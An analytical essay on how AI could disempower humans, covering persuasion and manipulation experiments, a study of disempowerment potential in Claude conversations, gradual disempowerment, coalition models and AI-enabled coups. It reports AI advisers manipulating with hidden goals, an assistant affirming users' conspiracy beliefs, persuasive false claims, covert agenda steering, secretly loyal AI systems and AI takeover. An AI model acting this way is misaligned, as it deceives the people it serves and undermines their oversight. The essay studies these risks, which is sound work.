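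In the studies on public policy, an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the health studies, however, the version with instructions to manipulate was better at reversing people's preferences. So an adviser with a hidden goal may not need many manipulative techniques to steer a policy discussion, and an inspector who counted those techniques in its memos could miss most of its influence.

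### Whether anyone's judgement is uncorrupted

Parents, schools, newspapers and advertisers shape everyone's preferences, and they had shaped the officials' preferences before any AI adviser arrived. A sceptic could therefore say that the officials never had an uncorrupted judgement to lose, and that nobody has ever passed the third test.

This argument goes too far, because it would also erase the difference between teaching people and brainwashing them. The test still works if all preferences have been shaped by something, as long as some ways of shaping them leave people able to respond to reasons and others don't.

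Disempowerment also means having less power than one would otherwise have. If officials would otherwise rely on a lobbyist and a partisan newspaper, they could have more effective influence with an AI adviser, even one that misleads them once a year. Similarly, officials who are ill informed because their AI adviser is honest but mistaken have lost power only if they would have known better without it.

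The number of influences matters too. People who hear from many sources with different aims can play them off against one another, and no single source's aims explain what they end up thinking. But if one AI system, or many copies of it, wrote the cabinet's briefings, the newspapers' editorials and the opposition's speeches, its aims might explain what both sides of a political debate say.

The sceptic is right that whoever judges what the officials would conclude if they reasoned freely could use that judgement to dismiss any decision they disliked. Critics made the same complaint about Lukes's third dimension of power, which seems to let theorists tell contented people what they really want. The danger is smaller if people use the test to investigate decisions rather than overrule them. For example, a rival team could brief the cabinet on a random sample of its past decisions and count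 how many the cabinet wanted to reverse. This would expose deception and fatigue fairly well, but it could easily miss a slow change in values.

### Evidence from conversations with an AI assistant

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of corrupted judgement in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the trees. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they then send.

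Under this definition, deferring to somebody or losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. A sailor who has satellite navigation is not disempowered by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The definition also concerns what happens, not what people could do, so the person who sent the misleading comment was disempowered even if they could have written a better one.

The definition used by Sharma and colleagues is narrower than the third test in one way, because it covers the quality of a person's judgement but not how much depends on it. They accept that a prisoner can be situationally empowered by seeing the situation clearly and acting on their own values within it. The definition is also broader in another way, because it counts anybody with a false belief as disempowered to some extent, even if no one gained any power by it.

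The researchers used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after filtering out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Transcripts rarely reveal what people truly value, so the ratings mostly concern the *potential* for disempowerment. Anthropic's summary of the research gives roughly these rates:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
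|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote their romantic messages word for word. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, versus under 1% of those about software development. Evidence of actual distortion was much rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

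Most of these users are more like the tired officials than like ministers with deceptive advisers. As Anthropic points out, they usually asked Claude what to do or say and accepted the answer with little resistance.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave high ratings, and a cabinet deceived by its advisers might likewise be pleased with them.

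In the same sample, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or a different kind of user was leaving ratings.

A single transcript leaves out most of what the third test requires, such as what the user valued beforehand, whether they consulted a friend afterwards, and whether they regretted the decision a year later. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in their main sample, but their method could hardly have found a slow change like the officials', which took ten years and drew no complaints.

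### A feed that changed whom people followed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues followed people for longer in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed of posts selected and ordered by an algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people, roughly three quarters of whom already used the algorithmic feed.

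Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who did not switch. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the other party did not measurably change.

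Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began following the activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, because the researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways. They did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

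If the explanation is right, the third test is harder to apply. One way to answer Lukes's question about what people would want outside someone's influence is to remove the influence and ask them. But users who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts they chose while using it, so its effects continue. In the same way, dismissing the advisers would not restore the officials' old values.

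The experiment shows that software can move political opinions by selecting what people see, without arguing with them or telling them anything false. But it doesn't show that anybody manipulated the users, because it didn't examine whether X's staff intended the effect, and the users themselves chose to follow the new accounts. It also can't establish which group was closer to an informed view, because a chronological feed isn't a neutral source of information either.

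### How persuasive chatbots are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

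The debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The advantage seems to come from how much AI can write. The human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made an AI system write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. If a cabinet accepted only short memos, its AI advisers might therefore lose much of their advantage over human ones, though nobody has tested this.

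*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier series of experiments with 76,977 British adults, also found that AI systems persuade best when they make many factual claims. Fact-checkers and an AI system assessed the accuracy of those claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to rely on information, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

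These conversations are hard to classify. They look like rational persuasion because the AI system openly gives reasons and the listener weighs them. But few people could check 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, and many of the claims were false. A minister persuaded this way would have many reasons for approving a plan but might not know which were true.

AI can also get people to act without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was close to zero in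 both studies. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A signature on a petition or a cabinet paper is therefore a poor guide to whether the signer has been convinced.

The researchers paid the participants in all these experiments. Unpaid people, who can close the window, may never spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot.

### From individual opinions to a whole society

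Persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation shifts one person's opinion when nobody is arguing the other side. Whether these shifts add up to control of a society depends partly on their direction. Suppose a million people each move five points on a 100-point scale. The average opinion moves five points if everyone moves the same way, but typically only about 5/√1,000,000, or 0.005 points, if the directions are random and independent.

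If rival parties had equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. A single system that everyone used, with one consistent bias, would not be offset in this way. Of these examples, X's algorithm comes closest to pushing all users in the same direction, because it promoted conservative content to users of all parties, but Democrats' views hardly changed.

A change in opinion also doesn't show that control of a society has changed. None of these studies measured whether a law passed or a government fell, and a shift in average opinion may not affect either. If it does change a law, the public still passes the second test, because the law changed when people's judgements did. To show that people had lost effective influence, a study would have to establish that better-informed citizens would have judged differently and that institutions such as courts and a free press had failed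 to correct the error.

The experiments could also understate the danger. A cabinet has perhaps twenty members, so persuading them is a much smaller task than persuading an electorate. Ministers also can't ignore their briefings as easily as a voter can ignore a chatbot, and they may rely on the same adviser for years. But unlike most participants in these experiments, ministers have staff, rivals and journalists to point out what the adviser left out. Without experiments on officials, it is hard to know which of these differences matters more.

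Sharma and colleagues suggest another way small individual effects could add up. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the assistants distort what their human teammates say and do, and the teams still outperform people without AI, a growing share of economic and cultural work could express values that the people doing it don't hold, even though they approve every piece of it. This prediction can't be tested with the data from Claude conversations, which show individuals one conversation at a time and not the markets in which they compete.

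## Losing control as a species rather than as individuals

A society can end up in a situation nobody wants even if AI leaves every member's judgement intact, because the outcome depends on how people's choices combine as well as on the choices themselves. A group can therefore lack control over its future while each member controls their own affairs. It can also have control that its members lack as individuals.

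### Free choices in a world nobody steers

In the unwanted arms race, rival states automate their armed forces although none of them wants the result. Suppose there are five states, each with a well-informed government and honest advisers. Leaving aside mixed cases, each government ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. It automates its army and the others don't.
2. Nobody automates.
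3. Everybody automates.
4. The others automate and it doesn't.

The five governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by automating, whatever the others do, so all five automate and get the third outcome on their list, although they could all have had the second.

Each of the five governments has effective influence over its own army, which would keep its human soldiers if the government judged that best. But suppose all five came to prefer "everybody automates" to "nobody automates". They would still automate, for the same reasons as before. Since they would automate whether they all dreaded a world with automated armies or all welcomed it, their shared judgement of that world has no influence on whether it comes about.

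Human governments make every decision in this story, so Bales would presumably not call it disenfranchisement, which requires humans to lack influence over civilisation's direction. It looks more like a failure of power-with, the ability to act together.

Britain during the Second World War shows the opposite mismatch. The government rationed food and clothing, conscripted men and, from December 1941, young unmarried women, and could order workers into particular jobs. People had far fewer choices than in peacetime. But Parliament could still bring down a prime minister, as it did with Neville Chamberlain in May 1940, and voters replaced Winston Churchill in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended. The country chose a goal, reached it, and could have changed it along the way.

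Limiting individuals can even give a group control. If the five states sign a treaty against automated armies and can enforce it, each loses an option, but all get an outcome they prefer.

### Left out by many AI systems

The arms race could become a more complete loss if the automated armies began to pursue aims of their own. Carlsmith thinks that many AI systems could leave humans "permanently and collectively disempowered" just as the single world-ruling system people often imagine could. The systems might be about equally capable, and might compete and make deals with one another. What matters is "whether humans have been left out". Carlsmith would consider the human position tenuous once nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and driving most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

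Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee in a large forest may spend all day choosing where to go and what to eat, until a logging company arrives. More choices of this kind would not help it, because none would affect what the company does.

Carlsmith calls this sort of argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI. The comparison also complicates a definition of disempowerment as a loss, because chimpanzees never decided anything as a species. If humans disempowered them, they must have lost something other than the power to decide together.

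### Whether humanity ever had control

Some critics think humanity can't lose control because it never had it, an objection that Chin and colleagues attribute to Edward Lee. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or climate change, for example. If humanity has always drifted, AI might change the direction of the drift without taking control away from anyone.

To assess this, we need to know what it takes for a group to be in control. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can be an agent in its own right, much as a person is. It must represent how things are, have aims for how they should be, and be able to act on both, and it must do all this reasonably consistently.

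Groups find it harder to be consistent than one might expect. Suppose a committee of three is deciding whether to support a ban on automated armies. Its members agree that they should support the ban only if such armies are dangerous enough and inspectors could verify compliance.

| Member | Dangerous enough? | Verifiable? | Support a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
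| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a ban and rejects the ban. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats members equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

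The committee can avoid this problem by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows from them. It will then support a ban that two of its three members oppose. The committee's view depends on its members' views but is not the sum of them, which is partly why List and Pettit think a group's agency is something over and above that of its members.

Humanity as a whole usually meets none of these conditions, but it has come close on particular issues. The best example is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Expert panels report on the state of the atmosphere, and governments meet to revise the phase-out schedule and carry it out through national laws.

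The arrangement can also correct itself. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This sequence has all the parts of what Chin and colleagues call a control loop.

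The treaty also changed the kind of incentives that drive an arms race. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country had less to gain by letting others give them up alone, and a fund helped poorer countries with the cost of switching. Phasing out the chemicals was easier than disarmament, since fairly few companies made them and substitutes were being developed, but the treaty is enough to show that "never" is too strong.

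Chin and colleagues' definition of control applies to humanity as well as to individuals, but they consider individuals distinctive because a person's goals are settled in "a single locus of agency". A company's board can settle the company's goals in a similar way. Humanity has no equivalent body with authority over all subjects, and the ozone treaty covers only one. Chin and colleagues say that one way a group can lack control is by being unable to "come together" to choose goals, which is humanity's ordinary condition on most questions.

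### Three things humanity could lose

The objection has some force, then, but how much depends on what we think humanity had. At least three things could be at stake.

The most demanding form of collective control is *joint decision*, where people settle a question together, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Humanity does this so rarely that it has little of this kind of control to lose.

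People can also have *the ability to form a joint decision* without using it. That ability requires ways of communicating, institutions that can make binding agreements, means of checking that others keep them, and enough time. The five states in the arms race might have all of these and still not reach an agreement, in which case they would have failed to use their collective power rather than lacked it.

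Finally, *unplanned human influence* is the effect people have on the world by working, spending, raising children and telling stories, without anyone deciding the overall result. English speakers, for example, have changed their language over the last five centuries without a plan. If most people lost their taste for beef, there would be fewer cattle within a few years. This counts as effective influence because outcomes would change if people's judgements did, although it isn't control in the sense of setting and reaching a goal.

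Lee's objection is strongest if collective control means making decisions jointly. It is weaker if control means the ability to make such decisions, which people have sometimes used and could extend. It doesn't apply if control means unplanned influence, because drifting under the influence of billions of people is different from drifting under the influence of machines. Carlsmith makes a related point about companies in a footnote. Human organisations can do far more than any individual, but they are still constrained by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a company with no humans would not be.

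The distinction also complicates the case of the unwanted arms race. States had arms races long before AI, so another one would not by itself show that humanity had lost anything. Humanity would lose some of its ability to decide together if AI made agreements harder to reach or check. Satellites let the Americans and Soviets count each other's missile silos during the Cold War, for example, but they can't count copies of a program. Humanity would also lose some unplanned influence if AI replaced human soldiers, who can refuse to fire.

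Humanity can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can lose control at once, and that this is more likely when they all rely on the same few systems. They cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's models could make thousands of firms fail together, whereas their human staff would have made more varied mistakes.

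### Institutions that need people

The argument for gradual disempowerment centres on AI influence that nobody planned. In the conference paper *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any system seizing power. They begin by explaining why these institutions serve people.

Institutions serve people partly because people have formal means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs enough people to carry out orders. In December 1989, the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu and his rule collapsed within days, even though no law gave soldiers a say in who governed Romania.

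AI would weaken this dependence by doing the work instead. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a company that makes hammers. Robots become available that can make hammers faster than its workers, and AI agents can handle the business side. The owner may be fond of the workers, but a rival that replaces its own can sell cheaper hammers. If the same thing happens across a whole economy, wages stop being the main way wealth reaches people, the state collects its taxes from machines and their owners, and workers lose the leverage they had from threatening to strike.

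Human influence over culture could shrink in a similar way. Stories, jokes and arguments have always had to pass through human minds to spread, which limits how far a culture can move from what humans care about. AI systems could write most of the new material and increasingly respond to each other's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses in different areas to reinforce each other. For example, the owners of an automated economy can pay for lobbying and media, and a public that spends its days with AI-written material may be less inclined to object.

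None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. The hammer company's robots do what its owner wants, and the owner does what the market rewards. People could also keep their votes throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those votes may have less influence when the state no longer depends on voters for anything else.

The central question is how much less institutions would do for people they no longer needed. States already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. They may do this out of decency or habit, or because pensioners have votes and working relatives, whom the state does need. Countries that live on oil give some indication of what happens when a government can do without its citizens' taxes. Several are autocracies that buy their citizens' acquiescence, though political scientists disagree about how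 far oil is to blame. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. However, Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and army.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, leave out society's reaction and treat technology as something that happens to people. Both accounts contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but, according to Jedlička, no negative feedback, in which growing harm provokes a response that slows the process.

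Workers have responded this way many times before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could also form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and the two sides could end up in open conflict.

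Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate. Both differ from the United States, where most leading AI systems come from. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent" would have to happen under all these governments.

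The best reply, I think many defenders of the argument would say, is that resistance usually works through the very dependence that AI removes.

The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers. The textile workers had less bargaining power, and the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. If AI replaces both workers and soldiers, strikes will do employers little harm and rioters won't be able to win over the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to hold off a revolution, although Jedlička complains that their paper barely develops the point.

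Differences between countries may not prevent humanity from losing control if the countries compete. A state that keeps human workers and soldiers for its citizens' sake could fall behind one that doesn't, so countries could end up in an arms race that none of them wants. Whether such a state would fall far enough behind to matter is an empirical question, and rich countries have kept expensive labour protections for decades despite competition from countries without them.

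The critique's point about timing holds up best against this reply. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, possibly long before it arrives. People who act on a forecast can act while institutions still need them. Collective action does sometimes happen before the worst damage. For example, governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

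Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. Some paths may still end in disempowerment, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. The critique therefore gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the mechanism behind such a decline is wrong. It also implies that disempowerment would be harder to recognise early, because people can protest loudly even when they have very little bargaining power left.

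### Counting the groups that can decide

Such disputes would be easier to settle if someone could measure how much collective power people had left. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to do this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a single choice.

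The central idea is a *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A coalition C is decisive for option x over y if the larger group chooses x over y whenever everyone in C prefers x, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, which is narrower than Bales's use of "disenfranchisement", fewer humans take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. In *agenda control*, AI systems influence which options reach the humans who decide.

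A five-seat council with majority rule makes these easier to compare. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 such coalitions. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Humans lose control unevenly as AI members take seats. The first AI member holds only a fifth of the seats, but its arrival eliminates six of the ten possible all-human bare majorities. If coalitions of four and five members are also counted, the number of all-human decisive coalitions falls from 16 to 5 with the first AI member, to 1 with the second, and to none with the third.

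With two AI members, the three humans still hold a majority of the seats and can pass anything they all agree on. But if the AI members always vote together, they settle every question on which the humans disagree. Three people can vote yes or no in eight ways, and they disagree in six of them.

Human disenfranchisement changes the figures in a different way. Suppose the council abolishes two of its five seats because an AI system now does most of the preparatory work. Any two of the remaining three members form a majority, so the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three and their size from three to two. Every coalition is still entirely human, but fewer people take part.

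### Control of the agenda

Agenda control can happen without changing any of these numbers. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the three pathways, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out. A majority that would have chosen a missing option is decisive in theory, but never gets to vote for it.

Even an AI secretary that leaves nothing out can have this power if it chooses the order of the votes. Suppose all five council members are human and have to choose between three plans:

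- Two members prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two members prefer B to C and C to A.
- One member prefers C to A and A to B.

A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the council votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. By choosing the order of the votes, the secretary can get any plan it likes without casting a vote, deceiving anyone or hiding an option, as long as it knows the members' preferences and they vote sincerely. Human secretaries and committee chairs have had the same opportunity for centuries, but an AI system that organised the business of thousands of councils could use it more consistently.

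### The end state, and what the coalitions leave out

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The council with three AI members hasn't reached that state, because nine mixed coalitions could still win a vote. It would in effect reach it if the three AI members always voted together, since no other member's vote could then change the outcome.

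An end state with exactly one minimal coalition doesn't by itself imply that humans have lost power. A council of five humans that requires unanimity has one, consisting of all five members. A country where one person decides everything also has one, consisting of that person, though this is a different problem from humans losing power as a species. The description of the end state therefore has to include who belongs to the coalition.

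Boudreaux expects the end state to be irreversible because AI systems might not return power, people might have lost the skills to take it back, and removing the systems could be costly. These reasons are practical; the mathematics alone does not make the end state irreversible.

Counting coalitions also assumes that we know who the members are and what rule they follow. That works for a council or a company board, but much of what governs people's lives has no defined membership or decision rule. Speakers change a language and shoppers change what farmers grow without belonging to any decision-making body, so people could lose much of this unplanned influence before any coalition changed.

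The count also takes members' judgements as given. Even if the approving cabinet's advisers deceive it, all of its decisive coalitions are still human. Boudreaux suggests watching other signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These would help identify the officials who are too tired to read, but a low override rate could also mean the advice is good.

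An AI member might even give people influence rather than replace it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory for a different purpose, modelling an AI system as a procedure that turns many people's preferences into a decision. If one of the council's AI members reliably voted as a million citizens wanted, the table would show a lost human seat, even though more people might have a say than before.

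The unwanted arms race shows how much can depend on whether a coalition is able to form. The world stays free of automated armies only if all five states refrain from building them. A decisive coalition therefore exists for the outcome they prefer, and all of its members answer to humans, but it fails because each member gains by leaving.

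## Whether rule by a few people using AI counts

In the single-ruler case, one person governs the world through AI systems that follow orders. This person might be the former head of an AI company, and decides every important question alone, from hospital budgets to whether to colonise Mars. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether humanity has lost power, because "humanity" can mean humans as opposed to machines, or nearly all people.

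On the *any human* reading, humanity keeps its power as long as at least one person influences where civilisation goes. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement fits this reading, since it counts even a dictator's whims as human influence. On the *nearly all humans* reading, humanity has lost its power once almost everyone has lost theirs, whoever or whatever holds it now. Rule by one person using AI would therefore count as disempowerment on the second reading but not the first.

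Bales also mentions a group that uses AI to seize power, "thereby disempowering all other humans". This is consistent with the definition of disenfranchisement, because disenfranchisement is only one of Bales's three forms of disempowerment. The single ruler doesn't disenfranchise humanity, but does dominate nearly everyone and may incapacitate them too.

Chin and colleagues assign control to particular entities, and point out that AI can strengthen a government's control at the expense of its people. On this approach, saying who gained control and who lost it fully describes a single ruler's case. But anyone forecasting "human disempowerment" still has to say which loss of control they mean.

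### What each reading is for

The any-human reading suits someone who wants to know whether human values will shape the future. Even a selfish ruler probably enjoys friendship and games, while AI systems might pursue goals that no person cares about.

But rule by a human doesn't guarantee that the future will reflect values most people share. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) treats human takeover and AI takeover as separate outcomes and compares the values of whoever would end up in charge. In this rough research note, Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, while developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest. A person who seized the world would also probably be atypical, and could be vengeful or sadistic. However, an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to align AI had failed, and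 systems trained mostly on economic tasks might use the future for things of little value to people.

Even someone who rejects Davidson's conclusion should accept that it could be true of some rulers. Less of what people value would survive under a sadist than after a takeover by AI systems that cared about friendship and fairness. Under the any-human reading, though, only the AI takeover would count as disempowerment.

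Another difficulty is that AI systems might go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler dies. A human's values would then steer civilisation, although no living human could change its course. In a footnote about extinction, Bales suggests that humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation if AI systems carried out a plan humans had left behind. If so, humanity could avoid disenfranchisement even after everyone had died.

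The reading that counts the disempowerment of nearly all humans is about who has a say in decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a world where a handful of people make all the important decisions as "the political disempowerment of almost all humans". It acknowledges that the rulers might let most people live better than today's billionaires. Those people would be able to build a good life, but they would have no say in whether they kept it.

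### How many people have to be left out

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could end up with "a single country, a single company, or even just one person". The number of people left without power would differ greatly between these cases. The figures below are illustrative, and the last row assumes a country with about as many people as the United States.

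| Who decides for the world | People with a say | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0.00000001% |
| A ruling group | 1,000 | 0.00001% |
| One state, run by its officials | 1 million | 0.01% |
| One state, run by an elected government | 240 million voters | 3% |

None of these worlds counts as disempowerment under the any-human reading. The first three clearly count under the nearly-all reading, but the elected government is harder to classify.

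We first need to define "having a say". A single vote almost never decides a national election, and would be even less likely to decide one in a world democracy. If having a say meant being able to change the outcome alone, a single ruler would take almost no say away from anybody.

Decisive coalitions give a better measure. If one member of the five-seat council becomes a dictator, the other four no longer belong to any minimal decisive coalition, so they have lost the chance to be part of a group that gets its way. Voters under a single ruler have lost that chance too.

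By this measure, a world government elected by one country would leave out 97% of humanity. How much the state controls matters as well as how many people it excludes. Chileans can't vote in American elections today, but they aren't powerless, because their own government decides most of what happens in Chile. They would lose their say to the extent that the dominant state took over those decisions.

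Definitions set different thresholds. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, requires that one actor or a small group uses AI to "severely disempower a majority of people", and that this becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. A majority is a much lower threshold than nearly everyone. The 80,000 Hours definition concerns a very small number of rulers without effective oversight, so it might not cover the elected government, at least while 240 million people could still vote it out.

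Most people would probably accept 97% as "nearly all" and reject 55%. They might well disagree with each other about 82%, which is roughly the share of the world's people who live outside India and so the relevant figure if India were the dominant state. Any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but the conclusion about the single ruler doesn't depend on one.

### What people had to lose

The number of people who lose power also depends on how much they had before. 80,000 Hours reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and more than 800 million live on less than $3 a day. It also says that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Power is therefore very unequal today, but nobody has close to all of it.

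The single ruler would take away a meaningful vote from only the two billion or so people who have one today. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already weak in many ways. His clearest example is North Korea, whose people would have changed their form of government long ago if they had almost any say in it. They might notice little difference if a world ruler replaced their own.

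People could also lose the leverage they have because rulers need workers and soldiers. Even a dictatorship's subjects have some of this leverage, and they would lose it if AI did the work instead. A single ruler who relied on AI would therefore take power from nearly everyone, though North Koreans would lose less than Norwegians, who also have meaningful votes to lose.

A fairer baseline would be a world where everyone has an equal say. By that standard, most people already lack power. Stead and Hobbs write that repressive regimes and severe inequality cause widespread disempowerment today. If lacking a free vote were enough to count as disempowerment, the world would have passed their majority threshold before anyone built advanced AI. Their definition covers something new only because it also requires that AI enable the concentration of power and that the result be severe and entrenched.

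An equal world is a good standard for what people are owed, but measuring disempowerment against it counts people as disempowered whenever they lack power, even if they never lost any. Using today's world as the baseline has the opposite problem, because it ignores power that people would have gained. For example, if a general uses AI to seize a dictatorship a year before its first free election, the citizens lose a vote they would have had, but a comparison with their position before the coup would miss that loss.

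The baseline that best fits the idea of a loss is therefore what people would have had if no one had seized power. It is also the hardest to establish, because we would have to know whether the election would have gone ahead and whether the general would have respected the result.

### Coups, concentration and AI takeover

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study a narrower outcome in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which one person or a small group seizes control of a state. They are concerned with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describe three ways these systems could make a coup easier:

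- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems would then build into their successors.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

A plotter might not need to control the whole army. According to the report, a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

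Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that a coup in the country leading in AI could eventually give its leaders control of the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours argues that seizing one government would not yet amount to extreme concentration of power, because even the most powerful government doesn't make all the important decisions today.

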